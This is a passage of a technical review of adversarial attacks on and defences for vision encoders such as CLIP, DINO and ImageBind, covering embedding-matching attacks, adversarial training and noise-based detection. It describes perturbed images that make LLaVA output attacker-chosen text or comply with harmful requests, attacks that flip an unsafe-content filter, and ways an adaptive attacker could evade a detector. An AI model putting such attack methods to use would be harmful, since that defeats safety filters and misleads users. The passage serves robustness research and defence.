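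They also measure how much freedom a network leaves for metamers near a given input, which depends on the size of the Jacobian's null space. As with ImageBind, that number alone doesn't show whether the network ignores anything important. Metamers help test this, because a person looks at an image that the network treats like the reference and says whether it still shows the object.

### Metamers for several networks at once

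If one network's metamers are unrecognisable because of that network's quirks, an image that is a metamer for several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, with vision transformers among the networks. They started from an almost uniform grey image and took 10 steps of projected gradient descent towards a match in one network, then 10 in the next, cycling through the group for 40,000 steps in total. The bound on the pixels was too large to have any practical effect. They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

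The paper then measured how often about 25 networks outside the group gave a metamer the expected label. For metamers made with a group of four convolutional networks, average accuracy was 48% for early layers, 55% for middle layers and 42% for late layers. Late-layer metamers made with single networks had scored below 20% in most of the earlier experiments. So metamers are unrecognisable partly because of the quirks of single networks.

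Four standard vision transformers (ViT-B, DeiT-S, Swin-B and XCiT-S) did not benefit in the same way, and their late-layer metamers looked unnatural and scored poorly. Metamers from adversarially trained versions of these four looked like clear, natural reconstructions of the reference photograph, but other networks often mislabelled them. Lukas and colleagues suggest that transformers preserve an image's overall appearance but lose fine details that convolutional networks need.

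The scores may also partly reflect the networks that produced them. Lukas and colleagues note that small changes can make those networks misclassify an image that a person identifies easily. If a metamer looks like a clear photograph of a dog and a network calls it something else, the fault may lie with that network rather than the transformer. Lukas and colleagues used only networks and image-quality measures to score recognisability, so their results do not settle whether vision transformers have less human-like invariances than convolutional networks.

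### Stretch-and-Squeeze

A metamer search returns one image out of an enormous set, and another search may return a very different one. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such search, Stretch-and-Squeeze (SnS). It starts with one output unit of a classifier, such as the unit for "cup", and a reference image that activates it strongly. It then looks for an image that differs as much as possible from the reference in a chosen layer (the stretch) but still activates the unit about as strongly (the squeeze).

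SnS needs no gradients. A separate network, trained on natural images, turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. In each of up to 500 rounds, an evolutionary algorithm generates 50 codes and measures how well each picture meets the two goals. It ranks one picture above another if the first is at least as good on both goals and better on one, and uses the best 30% to produce the next round's codes.

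How the image changes depends on which layer is stretched. In ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, and stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour. Stretching a late layer tended to change the viewpoint or add more copies of the object. People also disregard viewpoint when they name a cup, so the invariance found at late layers is much closer to human invariance than deep-layer metamers suggest.

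Tausani and colleagues tested this with 25 people, who saw each picture for a twentieth of a second and chose among twelve categories. With an ordinarily trained ResNet50, people recognised the late-layer SnS images more often than those from the middle layer or the pixels. The team also made metamers from the same photographs and compared the two methods, using other networks instead of people. In each pair of percentages below, the first is for ordinarily trained networks and the second for adversarially trained ones. Guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

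| Layer | Metamers recognised | SnS images recognised | Distance, metamer to reference | Distance, SnS image to reference | Distance, two photographs of one category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels | 99.9%, 98.9% | 39.7%, 22.4% | 0.8 | 281 | 143 |
| Middle | 93.9%, 88.3% | 47.6%, 25.6% | 978 | 1,935 | 1,478 |
| Late | 31.0%, 12.1% | 77.9%, 63.6% | 357 | 858 | 385 |

The top row is unsurprising because a metamer that matches a photograph's pixels is nearly a copy of it. The order reverses in the late layer, where SnS images are far easier to recognise than metamers even though they lie more than twice as far from the reference.

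Both sets of images came from the same encoder, so the difference must come from the searches, which differ in at least two ways. A metamer search can use any pattern of pixels, including noise that no camera would produce. SnS is limited to images that its generator can produce, which Tausani and colleagues say strongly biases the search towards natural-looking images. A late-layer metamer also has to reproduce about 25,000 activations, while an SnS image has to preserve only one.

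The distances in the table are another reason to doubt the late-layer metamers. On average they ended up 357 from their references, compared with 385 between two ordinary photographs of the same category, so the search hardly matched that layer at all. In the adversarially trained ResNet50 the match was close, with corresponding figures of 8 and 239. At least in this comparison, the low recognition of the ordinary network's metamers may be partly due to the search ending far from the reference, so it isn't a clean measure of what the network ignores.

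SnS is biased in the other direction because its generator, trained on natural images, makes almost any result look more natural. This contributes to the high recognition scores. Searching for late-layer metamers with the same generator would separate its influence from the encoder's, but the closest test in the paper matched only pixels.

The images that an encoder treats as equivalent include both recognisable and unrecognisable ones, and which kind we find depends on the search. A noise-like metamer shows that the encoder tolerates some changes that people wouldn't, while a cup seen from another side shows that it also tolerates changes that people do. We can't tell from either example how much of the invariance is of each kind.

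Tausani and colleagues also ran SnS on two vision transformers, a ViT-B-16 trained on ImageNet and a CLIP image encoder with a linear classifier on top. Other networks were poor at recognising the images made by stretching pixels and considerably better at recognising those from layers 6 and 12, which looked much alike. The CLIP encoder had a small but consistent advantage. As with the ensemble metamers, no people took part in the transformer tests.

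### Order along natural changes

Everything above involves synthetic images. If embeddings track what pictures show, they should also change in an orderly way when a real object changes, for example when a dumpling gets more triangular. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) studied this in CLIP, using its shared space for images and sentences.

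They describe a change with two sentences, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The embeddings of the two sentences span a plane. The method splits an image's embedding into a part inside that plane, of length r, and a part z⊥ at right angles to it. It then rotates the first part by an angle φ and leaves the second alone:

γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the plane. CLIP chooses the class whose sentence has the largest dot product with the embedding, so the lead of one class over another takes the form A cos φ + B sin φ + C. Setting this to zero gives the exact angle at which the label changes. For example, a lead of 0.06 cos φ − 0.08 sin φ + 0.02 starts at 0.08 when φ is 0 and vanishes at about 48 degrees. Between such angles, the label is certain to stay the same along this path. For one picture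 of gyoza, it changed to "samosa" 77% of the way to "triangular". Making a samosa "round" turned it back into gyoza.

These confusions are plausible, but real pictures of changing objects might follow a different path through embedding space. Yang and colleagues therefore collected image sequences that show the change and fitted a second path through the embeddings of those images. They compared the share of each path over which the label stayed the same. Their baseline was an older method that blends the first and last images pixel by pixel.

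On sequences made by image-generating models, the sentences gave an average difference of 8.7 percentage points for changes in the shape of flowers, compared with 19.3 for blending. For the texture of pets, the figures were 7.4 and 18.1. On real photographs of cars, the sentences gave a difference of 11.3 points for colour and 8.2 for viewpoint, compared with 32.8 and 31.7 for blending. Aircraft were much harder. The sentences gave 26.8 points for viewpoint, compared with 31.9 for blending, and did slightly worse than blending for backgrounds.

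Directions that CLIP learned from language seem to predict fairly well how its embeddings of pictures change. The tests on real photographs are partly circular, though, because Yang and colleagues used the model itself to order the photographs. The generated sequences are better evidence because a different system made them. The method also assumes that cosine similarity measures how strongly an image shows a property. CLIP assigns labels this way, but people may see the image differently.

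The guarantee also does not cover small changes to pixels, because it starts from an embedding, whichever image produced it. If someone alters a photograph of a car so that it has the embedding of gyoza, the method will still correctly detect when the "gyoza" turns into a samosa. Embeddings can therefore behave in an orderly way under natural changes and still fail under attack, as this section's account requires.

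### Whether a feature nobody can see is semantic

One can accept all of this and still agree with Shams and colleagues, on the grounds that "semantic" refers to what an image depicts. A faint texture may accompany cats in photographs, but it isn't part of what makes something a picture of a cat. If an embedding changes from "cat" to "truck" because of that texture while a cat remains in plain view, then on this view the embedding was tracking something that only correlates with the class.

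On this view, a classifier is trained only to predict labels, so a tail is no more natural a cue than an equally predictive texture. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues that the experiments show such features are not just the result of overfitting to a particular training set. People may miss them because of limited visual acuity, or because they can't take in fine patterns spread over a whole image. The paper also describes a study that complicates the idea that these cues are hidden from people. Participants guessed which label a computer would give an adversarial image, and they did well above chance on most of the images.

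This reply works best for models trained on labels, such as MIL-VT after fine-tuning. DINOv3 and ImageBind were not trained to predict ImageNet classes, so their ability to separate those classes is a by-product of other training. One can still say that their hidden features are useful, but not that the features' purpose was to predict the class.

Usefulness also depends on the dataset, because Ilyas and colleagues define it by an average over a particular distribution of images. In the hospital that uses different cameras for diseased and healthy eyes, a camera's faint noise pattern would be a useful, non-robust feature. Test images from that hospital and the relabelling experiment would both confirm its usefulness, but they show only that a pattern predicts labels among images gathered the same way.

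Photographs from other hospitals and cameras would distinguish the cases better. If a texture still predicts retinopathy in those photographs, it may well be a sign of the disease that doctors have not learned to see, and it would be odd to deny it any medical meaning. If it stops predicting retinopathy, it was an artefact of the data collection. Even if the texture is a real sign, doctors couldn't check it by looking at the photograph, and an attacker could reverse it without their noticing.

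## The view that the fault lies in training and can be reduced

Ordinary training gives a network no reason to ignore patterns that people can't see. If that is why matching works, the embeddings of a network trained to ignore such patterns should be much harder to match. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019).

They began by making their own pairs of images with nearly identical embeddings. Using the second-to-last layer of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 as the embedding, they altered one random photograph until its embedding nearly matched another's, and it still looked almost exactly like the original. They argued that if an embedding encoded high-level features, two images could share an embedding only if they shared those features. The pairs therefore show that distance in the embedding does not match distance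 as people perceive it.

Shams and colleagues draw much the same conclusion from their pairs, but they call the problem inherent to the models' structure. Engstrom and colleagues treat it as largely fixable with a different training objective.

### Matching on an adversarially trained network

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the most harmful version of it that a search can find. It chooses the network's weights θ to minimise

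E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

where L is the classification loss, x an image, y its label and δ the change. Engstrom and colleagues found each harmful version with seven steps of projected gradient descent. Their bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of each pixel value separately, and they set it to 3.0. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a change of that length moves each value by about 0.0077, or two of the 255 steps. The changes with which Salman and colleagues matched ImageBind typically had a length of about 1.7, so they would fit inside this bound.

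People barely notice changes this small, so a network that learns to ignore them resembles human vision in at least that respect. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to convolution, which designers introduced to keep an object's position in the picture from affecting a network's output.

They then ran the matching objective on both kinds of network, allowing changes of length up to 1,000. This limit had no effect, since no two images of this size can be more than about 388 apart. On the ordinary network, the result often still looked like the source, but on the adversarially trained network it came to look like the target, though not an exact copy. This happened from various source photographs and from random noise, and also for targets unlike anything in the training set, including photographs of other classes and artificial patterns.

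Recovering an image from its embedding in this way is called representation inversion. Nearly the same procedure produces metamers, which are also easier to recognise when they come from adversarially trained networks.

The team also inverted weighted averages of two photographs' embeddings. The results changed plausibly from one photograph into the other with the adversarially trained network, but looked like two photographs laid over each other with the ordinary one. Increasing a single coordinate of the robust embedding could add a recognisable feature to a photograph, such as stripes.

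### The distance a match requires

Unbounded inversion leaves open whether a match also exists close to the source. To find out, Engstrom and colleagues limited the change to a length r and recorded how close the embedding could get to the target's:

d(r) = min ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖ / ‖f(t)‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

The ordinary network's embedding got close to the target's while the image stayed near the source. The adversarially trained network's embedding did not get close until the image was much farther from the source than the distance of 3.0 used in training.

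The curve suggests that the embedding doesn't change abruptly just outside the radius of 3.0, even though the training objective constrains it only within that radius. If it did, a change of length 4 might be enough for a match. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that for these networks, similar content may be necessary for similar embeddings, and that the effect is more than a by-product of local robustness. They add that when the bound was too tight for a match, the altered image still showed some visible features of the target.

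The curve alone supports a weaker conclusion, because adversarial training could have just made the network less sensitive everywhere. Suppose a change of length 3 never moved the embedding more than a tenth of the way to the target. A match would then need a change of length at least 30, whether or not the change meant anything to a person. The evidence for meaning must therefore come from what the inverted images look like, and the paper provides examples of these but no ratings from viewers.

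Gradient descent might also have missed a match close to the source. However, the same search on the same network reached the target's embedding when the bound was removed, so the gradients were at least informative.

The robust networks were less accurate on unaltered photographs. Each cell below gives accuracy on unaltered photographs, then accuracy under an attack of length 3.0.

| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
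| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted ImageNet (9 broad classes) | 98.0%, 4.7% | 92.4%, 81.9% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.1%, 0.1% | 57.9%, 35.2% |

Ordinary training does nothing to remove the weakness, but it probably doesn't create it. Sabour and colleagues could match embeddings about as well on one kind of random network as on a trained one.

### Turning the separating attack into a training method

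Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with labels. Retraining CLIP's vision transformers poses an extra problem, because other software already depends on their embeddings. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, for example, are language models that take in images through a fixed CLIP encoder, and they would stop working properly if retraining moved all the embeddings.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a method called FARE that avoids this and needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, f₀, and fine-tunes a second copy, f, to minimise

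L(f, x) = max ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖² over all z within ε of x at every pixel

The inner maximum is a separating attack, which moves the embedding of z as far as it can from the original encoder's embedding of x. The outer step adjusts f to reduce that distance. Because z = x is permitted, the loss is at least the squared distance between the new and old embeddings of the unaltered photograph. A low loss therefore guarantees both that the embedding resists the attack and that it has hardly moved from the original.

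Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that a small change to a picture's CLIP embedding can only slightly change its similarity to any sentence. If the embedding moves by a distance m, the cosine similarity changes by at most 2m divided by the embedding's length. For an embedding of length 10 that moves by 0.5, the limit is 0.1.

Training against separation also protects against matching, even though no target image appears in the loss. Suppose two photographs have original embeddings a distance D apart, and the loss for each is at most r². Then the first photograph's embedding stays at least D − 2r from the second's under every permitted alteration. If r is small compared with D, a close match within the bound is impossible. This guarantee covers only images whose true maximum loss is low, and training can only estimate that maximum.

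They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder for two passes over ImageNet photographs, using about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training. They trained one version against attacks bounded by 2/255 and another against attacks bounded by 4/255, and compared both with TeCoA, an earlier method that trains on the ImageNet class names. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), which proposes another text-guided method, describes FARE as a way to reduce TeCoA's overfitting. The next table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then under attacks bounded by 2/255 and 4/255.

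| Encoder (training bound) | ImageNet | Average of 13 other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 74.9%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 73.1%, 0.0%, 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2%, 62.3%, 37.3% | 60.0%, 43.6%, 27.0% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2%, 60.6%, 44.3% | 54.2%, 42.3%, 31.9% |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2%, 46.1%, 16.6% | 67.0%, 43.1%, 20.5% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4%, 52.4%, 33.3% | 61.1%, 45.9%, 32.4% |

A small amount of extra training thus raises the same architecture's accuracy under attack on ImageNet at 4/255 from 0% to between 17% and 44%. This is hard to reconcile with a limitation inherent to vision transformers. But the stronger FARE encoder still mislabels two thirds of ImageNet photographs at 4/255, so it is far from giving every image within the bound a distinctive embedding.

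FARE worked better as a defence when the attacker needed one exact output. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen texts, such as advice to sell one's stocks, using 25 altered photographs for each text. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded at both attack bounds, 2/255 and 4/255. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, no attempt succeeded at either bound. With the one trained at 2/255, none succeeded at 2/255 and three succeeded at 4/255.

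### Agreement with human judgements of similarity

If adversarial training brings embeddings closer to human perception, distances between them should predict which pictures people find similar. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on NIGHTS, a dataset of synthetic pictures in which people had judged which of two pictures was more like a third. An encoder is correct if it ranks the two the same way people did, which would happen half the time by guessing.

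The ordinary CLIP ViT-B/16 agreed with people in 85.1% of cases, and the FARE version in 90.6%. For DINO with the same architecture, agreement rose only from 90.2% to 90.9%. Under attacks of 4/255 on the third picture, agreement fell to 0.0% for ordinary CLIP and 1.1% for ordinary DINO, and to 71.5% and 72.2% for their FARE versions. On BAPPS, a set of small distorted image patches, the FARE version of CLIP also did better than the original without an attack, but fell to 19.3% under attack, well below chance.

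Adversarial training improved agreement with people even when nobody attacked the encoder. Croce and colleagues suggest that it suppresses non-robust features, which they expect to carry little meaning. This fits the results, but an encoder can also match human judgements closely on average without being robust. After further training on NIGHTS without adversarial images, the ordinary CLIP encoder agreed with people in 94.5% of cases, compared with 95.7% for the FARE version after the same training. Under attack, agreement fell to 0.0% for the ordinary encoder and 80.9% for the FARE version.

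### The closest test on a vision transformer

Croce and colleagues also ran the closest transformer equivalent of Engstrom's experiment. They fine-tuned DINO's ViT-B/16 with FARE at a bound of 4/255 and called the result R-DINO.

First, they inverted embeddings without a tight bound, starting from a noisy grey image. Inverting ordinary CLIP produced noise. Inverting R-DINO produced images with recognisable features of the original photograph, though often broken into squares, which they attribute to the transformer's patches. An adversarially trained convolutional CLIP encoder gave cleaner reconstructions. Starting from different noise changed these mainly by small shifts or a left-right flip, which people would also regard as unimportant.

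Second, they ran a bounded attack towards chosen images. The task was to detect indecent pictures by finding the most similar picture in a collection of 1,500, each labelled safe, unsafe or borderline. The attack took 16 pictures of the target class and minimised the average squared distance to their embeddings, after scaling every embedding to length 1. This is equivalent to maximising the cosine similarity to the average of the 16 scaled embeddings. The bound was 8/255, twice that used to train R-DINO.

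| Encoder | Attack | Correct label, before and after | Target label, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO | Unsafe to safe | 86.8%, 12.7% | 2.8%, 77.1% |
| R-DINO | Unsafe to safe | 84.4%, 67.1% | 12.0%, 26.9% |
| DINO | Safe to unsafe | 79.0%, 4.8% | 10.2%, 82.5% |
| R-DINO | Safe to unsafe | 80.2%, 54.6% | 11.0%, 36.7% |

The target-label rates are the most relevant to matching, but R-DINO mislabelled some pictures even before the attack, so the comparison has to subtract the pre-attack rates. The attack increased the share of unsafe pictures given the target label by about 74 percentage points with DINO, but only about 15 with R-DINO. For safe pictures, the increases were about 72 points with DINO and 26 with R-DINO.

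This is good evidence that adversarial training makes a vision transformer's embeddings harder to steer, but it doesn't settle the disagreement with Shams and colleagues, because an average of 16 embeddings can be harder to reach than a single photograph's embedding, and the table doesn't show how close the attack came. None of the studies discussed here ran a bounded match from one photograph to another on an adversarially trained vision transformer, though others may have. Running PRM on R-DINO at several bounds and plotting the remaining distance would give a transformer version of Engstrom's curve.

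### Protection without changing the encoder's weights

Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, leave all of DINOv2's weights alone. They append ten extra vectors, r, to the sequence of patches and train only these, to maximise

cos(f(r, x), f(x)) + cos(f(r, x′), f(x))

where x′ is an image altered by a separating attack on the original encoder. The first term keeps the embeddings of ordinary photographs in place, and the second brings the altered image's embedding back to where it was. Training took about 200 steps on 1,600 photographs.

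The cost was small. A linear classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell by half a percentage point on average, and segmentation, which labels every pixel, improved slightly. Under attacks of 8/255, the gains look dramatic:

| DINOv2 encoder | Similarity to original embedding, without and with tokens | Accuracy under attack, without and with tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.09, 0.93 | 0.0%, 31.9% |
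| Base | 0.05, 0.92 | 0.0%, 50.0% |
| Large | 0.06, 0.89 | 0.3%, 62.9% |
| Giant | 0.12, 0.89 | 0.3%, 63.1% |

However, the attacks used the encoder without the tokens, on the assumption that the defender keeps them secret. Pulfer and colleagues call this a white-box attack because the attacker knows the original model, but the attacker doesn't know the encoder that processes the image. They concede that an attacker might train similar tokens to build a better attack.

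Testing FARE only with attacks made for the original CLIP encoder would make it look almost invulnerable. Schlarmann and colleagues scored LLaVA's captions by their agreement with captions written by people. Photographs altered to defeat LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder reduced its score to 3.1. With the 4/255 FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 105.3 on the same photographs, about what it would score on unaltered ones. When the attack targeted the FARE version directly, the score fell to 40.9.

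Secrecy also has no bearing on the question of meaning. An encoder with ten fixed extra vectors is still a function from images to embeddings, so secrecy doesn't affect whether near-identical pairs exist for it. The published attacks don't search for such pairs.

Large transformers produce a few internal activations that are far bigger than the rest. In the examples Pulfer and colleagues plot, attacks on DINOv2 and OpenCLIP made these much smaller, and in DINOv2 the tokens restored them. If that is typical, part of the damage comes from disrupting something the whole network depends on, which looks more like a defect than a hidden feature of another class. But these were separating attacks, and disruption alone would not explain how a matching attack brings an embedding close to a chosen target.

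### Keeping accuracy on ordinary images

Adversarial fine-tuning usually reduces accuracy. *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRACE, a method for fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet that is meant to avoid this loss. GRACE allows only small, structured updates to the weights, so that the encoder stays close to the original. It trains the model to tolerate harmful changes to the weights as well as to the image, concentrating on layers where the loss curves most sharply. It also compares each image's ordinary embedding with its embeddings under an image attack and under changed weights, and penalises the volume that the three vectors span.

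That volume is an imperfect measure of agreement, because three vectors span no volume whenever they lie in one plane. The penalty would be almost zero if the two disturbed embeddings coincided, even at right angles to the ordinary one. The paper's measurements are more reassuring. With GRACE, the average embedding of a class under attack had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to its ordinary average, compared with 0.72 with TeCoA and 0.48 after ordinary fine-tuning.

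Each cell gives the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/32 on unaltered images, then under attacks of 4/255. PMG-AFT is another adversarial method that keeps the model close to the original encoder.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of 8 other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 63.4%, 0.0% | 59.3%, 0.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9%, 0.0% | 57.2%, 0.0% |
| FARE | 47.4%, 13.9% | 44.7%, 19.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 58.2%, 26.8% | 45.2%, 22.0% |
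| GRACE | 74.2%, 25.4% | 59.6%, 21.1% |

GRACE keeps nearly all the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, unlike the other adversarial methods in the comparison. If the result holds up, the loss of ordinary accuracy is less inevitable than the earlier studies suggested.

Chopra and colleagues report that GRACE has the highest "average adversarial" accuracy, 22.4% against 19.6% for PMG-AFT. But a quarter of that average is accuracy on unaltered photographs from two collections of naturally difficult images, which is why the original CLIP gets 8.8% despite failing under every attack. Without that quarter, GRACE no longer leads, averaging 22.4% to PMG-AFT's 22.6%.

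### Where the protection stops

Protection weakens when attacks exceed the bound used in training. The FARE encoder trained at 2/255 keeps 62% of its ImageNet accuracy at that bound and 22% at twice the bound. PRM's tighter bound of 0.02 is about 5/255, which is larger than the training bound of either FARE version, although the typical change to the eye photographs was under 2/255.

The FARE encoder trained against pixel changes of up to 4/255 also gives some protection against much larger changes, at least against one attack. Schlarmann and colleagues used altered images to try to make LLaVA comply with 40 harmful requests. With the original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 requests without the attack and 28 when pixels could change by up to 32/255. With the FARE encoder, it complied with 13 without the attack, 16 at 32/255 and 23 at 64/255. The researchers call this evaluation preliminary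 and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

The strength of the attack matters as much as its bound. The attack in the exact-text experiment ran for 10,000 iterations and was much less successful with 500. Chopra and colleagues used a single attack for their final accuracy figures, while Schlarmann and colleagues used two and counted an image as correct only if it survived both. But Croce and colleagues found that neither more iterations nor a gradient-free attack made much difference with their robust encoders, which makes a large hidden weakness less likely.

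Adversarial training helps least with closely related classes. With the 4/255 FARE encoder, accuracy under 4/255 attacks was 74.4% on STL-10, which has ten broad classes, but 12.7% on car models and 2.6% on aircraft models. GRACE, on its smaller encoder, scored 1.9% on cars and 0.7% on aircraft. Small visible details distinguish these classes, as they do neighbouring grades of retinopathy. The only medical images among the FARE study's 13 datasets come from pathology, where the original CLIP scored 52.0%, barely better than guessing between two labels. The medical networks that Mouton and colleagues trained adversarially were convolutional. None of these studies tested whether a vision transformer could learn to resist invisible changes to a fundus photograph and still notice a tiny lesion.

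## Whether the matched images are typical or exceptional

Any encoder that turns an image into a much shorter list of numbers must give some different images the same embedding. ImageBind takes in 150,528 pixel values and returns 1,024 numbers. If each number occupies 32 bits, there are at most 2^32,768 possible embeddings, but there are 2^1,204,224 possible images of that size at the usual 8 bits per pixel value. On average, at least 2^1,171,456 images must share each embedding, whatever the encoder learned in training.

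The same holds near any single image. The null space of ImageBind's Jacobian has at least 149,504 dimensions at every point. Wherever the Jacobian has its full rank of 1,024, the implicit function theorem implies that the image lies on a smooth 149,504-dimensional surface of images with exactly the same embedding.

Even an ideal encoder would have surfaces of different images that share the same embedding. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) note in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* that a representation that ignores viewpoint and lighting has discarded that information, so nobody can recover the exact image from it.

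Shared embeddings count against an encoder only if the images differ in content, and they are alarming only if a tiny change is enough to produce them. Counting establishes neither. The number 2^32,768 has nearly 10,000 digits, which is room enough to give every scene anyone could describe its own embedding. Nor does the number of free directions determine how far one must go from a photograph to reach a given target embedding. In the linear approximation, the shortest pixel change that closes an embedding error e has length

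√( Σ (e_k / s_k)² )

where e_k is the part of the error along the k-th embedding direction and s_k is the singular value for that direction. If the whole error has length 1 and lies along one direction, a singular value of 10 means that a change of length 0.1 is enough. A singular value of 0.01 means that it takes a change of length 100, which would ruin the picture. Two encoders can therefore have the same number of inputs and outputs but differ a thousandfold in how easy they are to match.

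The Imagenette runs gave images of parachutes the embeddings of fish with changes of about one step in 255, which counting alone can't show is possible. The runs did not show whether each matched image is isolated or has many neighbours like it.

### How much noise a matched image survives

Salman and colleagues anticipated the objection that their images are "essentially point-wise", meaning isolated exceptions. To test nearby images, they added Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by its own random amount. The noise has standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

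The researchers took one photograph from each of the ten Imagenette classes and made 100 noisy versions of each. ImageBind labelled all of them correctly when the noise's standard deviation (σ) was 0.3 or lower. Noise at 0.3 is heavy, typically shifting pixel values by about 76 of the 255 steps. At 0.5, ImageBind mislabelled some of the images. The 0.3 limit is approximate, because the paper also shows an image with noise of exactly 0.3 that ImageBind mistook for a church. Also, 100 correct labels for one photograph can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3%.

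Matched images were much more fragile. At σ = 0.02, noisy versions of a parachute image matched to a tench were still labelled "tench" with high confidence. At 0.03, most of them were labelled "parachute" again. The paper reports similar results for other images and classes.

Comparing these figures with the attack requires a common scale. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of 150,528 values has a total length very close to 388σ.

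| Change to the image | Typical change per pixel value | Total length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching attack on ImageBind | 0.0045 | 1.7 |
| Noise that matched images survived | 0.02 | 7.8 |
| Noise that returned most of them to the source's class | 0.03 | 11.6 |
| Noise that ordinary photographs survived | 0.3 | 116 |

A matched image is therefore not an isolated point. Noise can move it more than four times as far as the attack did, and ImageBind still gives it the target's label. But the original photograph, which has a different label, is only 1.7 away. The region with the target's label must be broad in nearly every direction around the matched image and narrow in the direction of the original photograph.

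Random noise hardly ever moves an image far in that direction. At a σ of 0.02, it moves the image by 7.8 in total, but typically by only about 0.02 along any one direction chosen in advance. Robustness to random noise is therefore weak evidence that a region is wide in the directions that matter.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, show directly that a small, optimised perturbation can often undo an attack, while random noise of the same maximum size almost never does. They attacked CLIP's classifications with a perturbation bound of 1/255, which reduced its average accuracy on 16 datasets from 61.51% to 2.70%. Adding random noise of up to 4/255 raised it only to 3.86%. They then replaced the noise with a perturbation of the same maximum size, optimised to move the embedding as far as possible from its starting position. This is a separating attack used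 as a defence. Two steps of projected gradient descent raised the average accuracy to 39.17%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly, to 59.75%.

They also measured how far noise n moves an embedding, relative to the embedding's length:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255, the embeddings of attacked images moved less than those of unaltered ones, and with stronger noise they moved more. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability". Measuring this movement complements the ImageBind tests, which recorded only labels, because a noisy image can keep the target's label even though its embedding has drifted well away from the target's. However, the CLIP images came from attacks on classification, and an attack that matches embeddings might leave its images in a different kind of region.

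For ImageBind, matched images return to the source's class when noise of strength 0.03 is added, which limits how large the matched regions can be. Nearly all noise of that strength has the same length, so the noisy versions lie in a thin shell at a distance of 11.6 from the matched image. In the parachute example, the target's class fills less than half of that shell. Around an ordinary photograph, the source's class fills nearly all of the shell at ten times that distance. This suggests that matched images lie in small pockets within a much larger region that belongs to the correct class.

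### Noise as a detector

The difference in fragility suggests a test for altered images, and Salman and colleagues propose one. The software classifies an image, adds noise, and classifies it again. If the two labels differ, it reports that someone has modified the image. On Imagenette, the accuracy of this test depended on the strength of the noise:

| Noise σ | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
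| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection accuracy | 50% | 64% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

The figures make sense if half of the tested images were altered. At 0.02, neither the altered nor the unaltered images change label, so the test passes them all and is right half the time. At 0.9, the noise overwhelms both kinds equally. If the test still caught every altered image at 0.7, an accuracy of 81% means it also wrongly flagged 38% of the unaltered ones.

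The 64% at a strength of 0.03 is harder to reconcile with the noise experiment. If the test flagged no unaltered images at that strength, it detected only 28% of the altered ones, yet most of the noisy versions in the parachute example had returned to their original class. The simplest explanation is that tolerance varies between images, and the parachute image was less tolerant than average.

The detector made no mistakes between 0.04 and 0.3, a wide range, partly because Imagenette's classes are very different from each other. Where classes are similar, as with neighbouring grades of retinopathy, moderate noise could change the label of many unaltered photographs, and the usable range might shrink or disappear. The paper acknowledges that the range may differ for another dataset but says the pattern should hold.

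A more serious limitation is that the attack in these tests made no attempt to evade the detector. An attacker who expected it could replace the matching loss with its average over noise:

L(x) = E[ ½ ‖f(x + n) − f(t)‖² ]

Each step would average the gradient over, say, 20 noisy copies, which would take 20 times as much computation. The search would then favour images whose noisy versions also match the target. Salman and colleagues report no such test, and the record of similar detectors is discouraging. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that researchers broke an earlier defence based on a related idea, and *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes adversarial images that withstand noise nearly as well as unaltered ones. Xing and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows about their counterattack might also get around it.

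The same experiment would give better evidence about the size of the matched regions than the existing noise tests do. The original loss doesn't reward an image for having neighbours that also match, so the search stops at the first image close enough to the target, even though wider regions may exist nearby. If the averaged loss found images that still matched after noise of 0.1 and looked unaltered, the detector would fail and the matched regions would be much larger than they now seem. If a serious effort found no such images, the fragility would more likely be a property of the encoder than of one search method.

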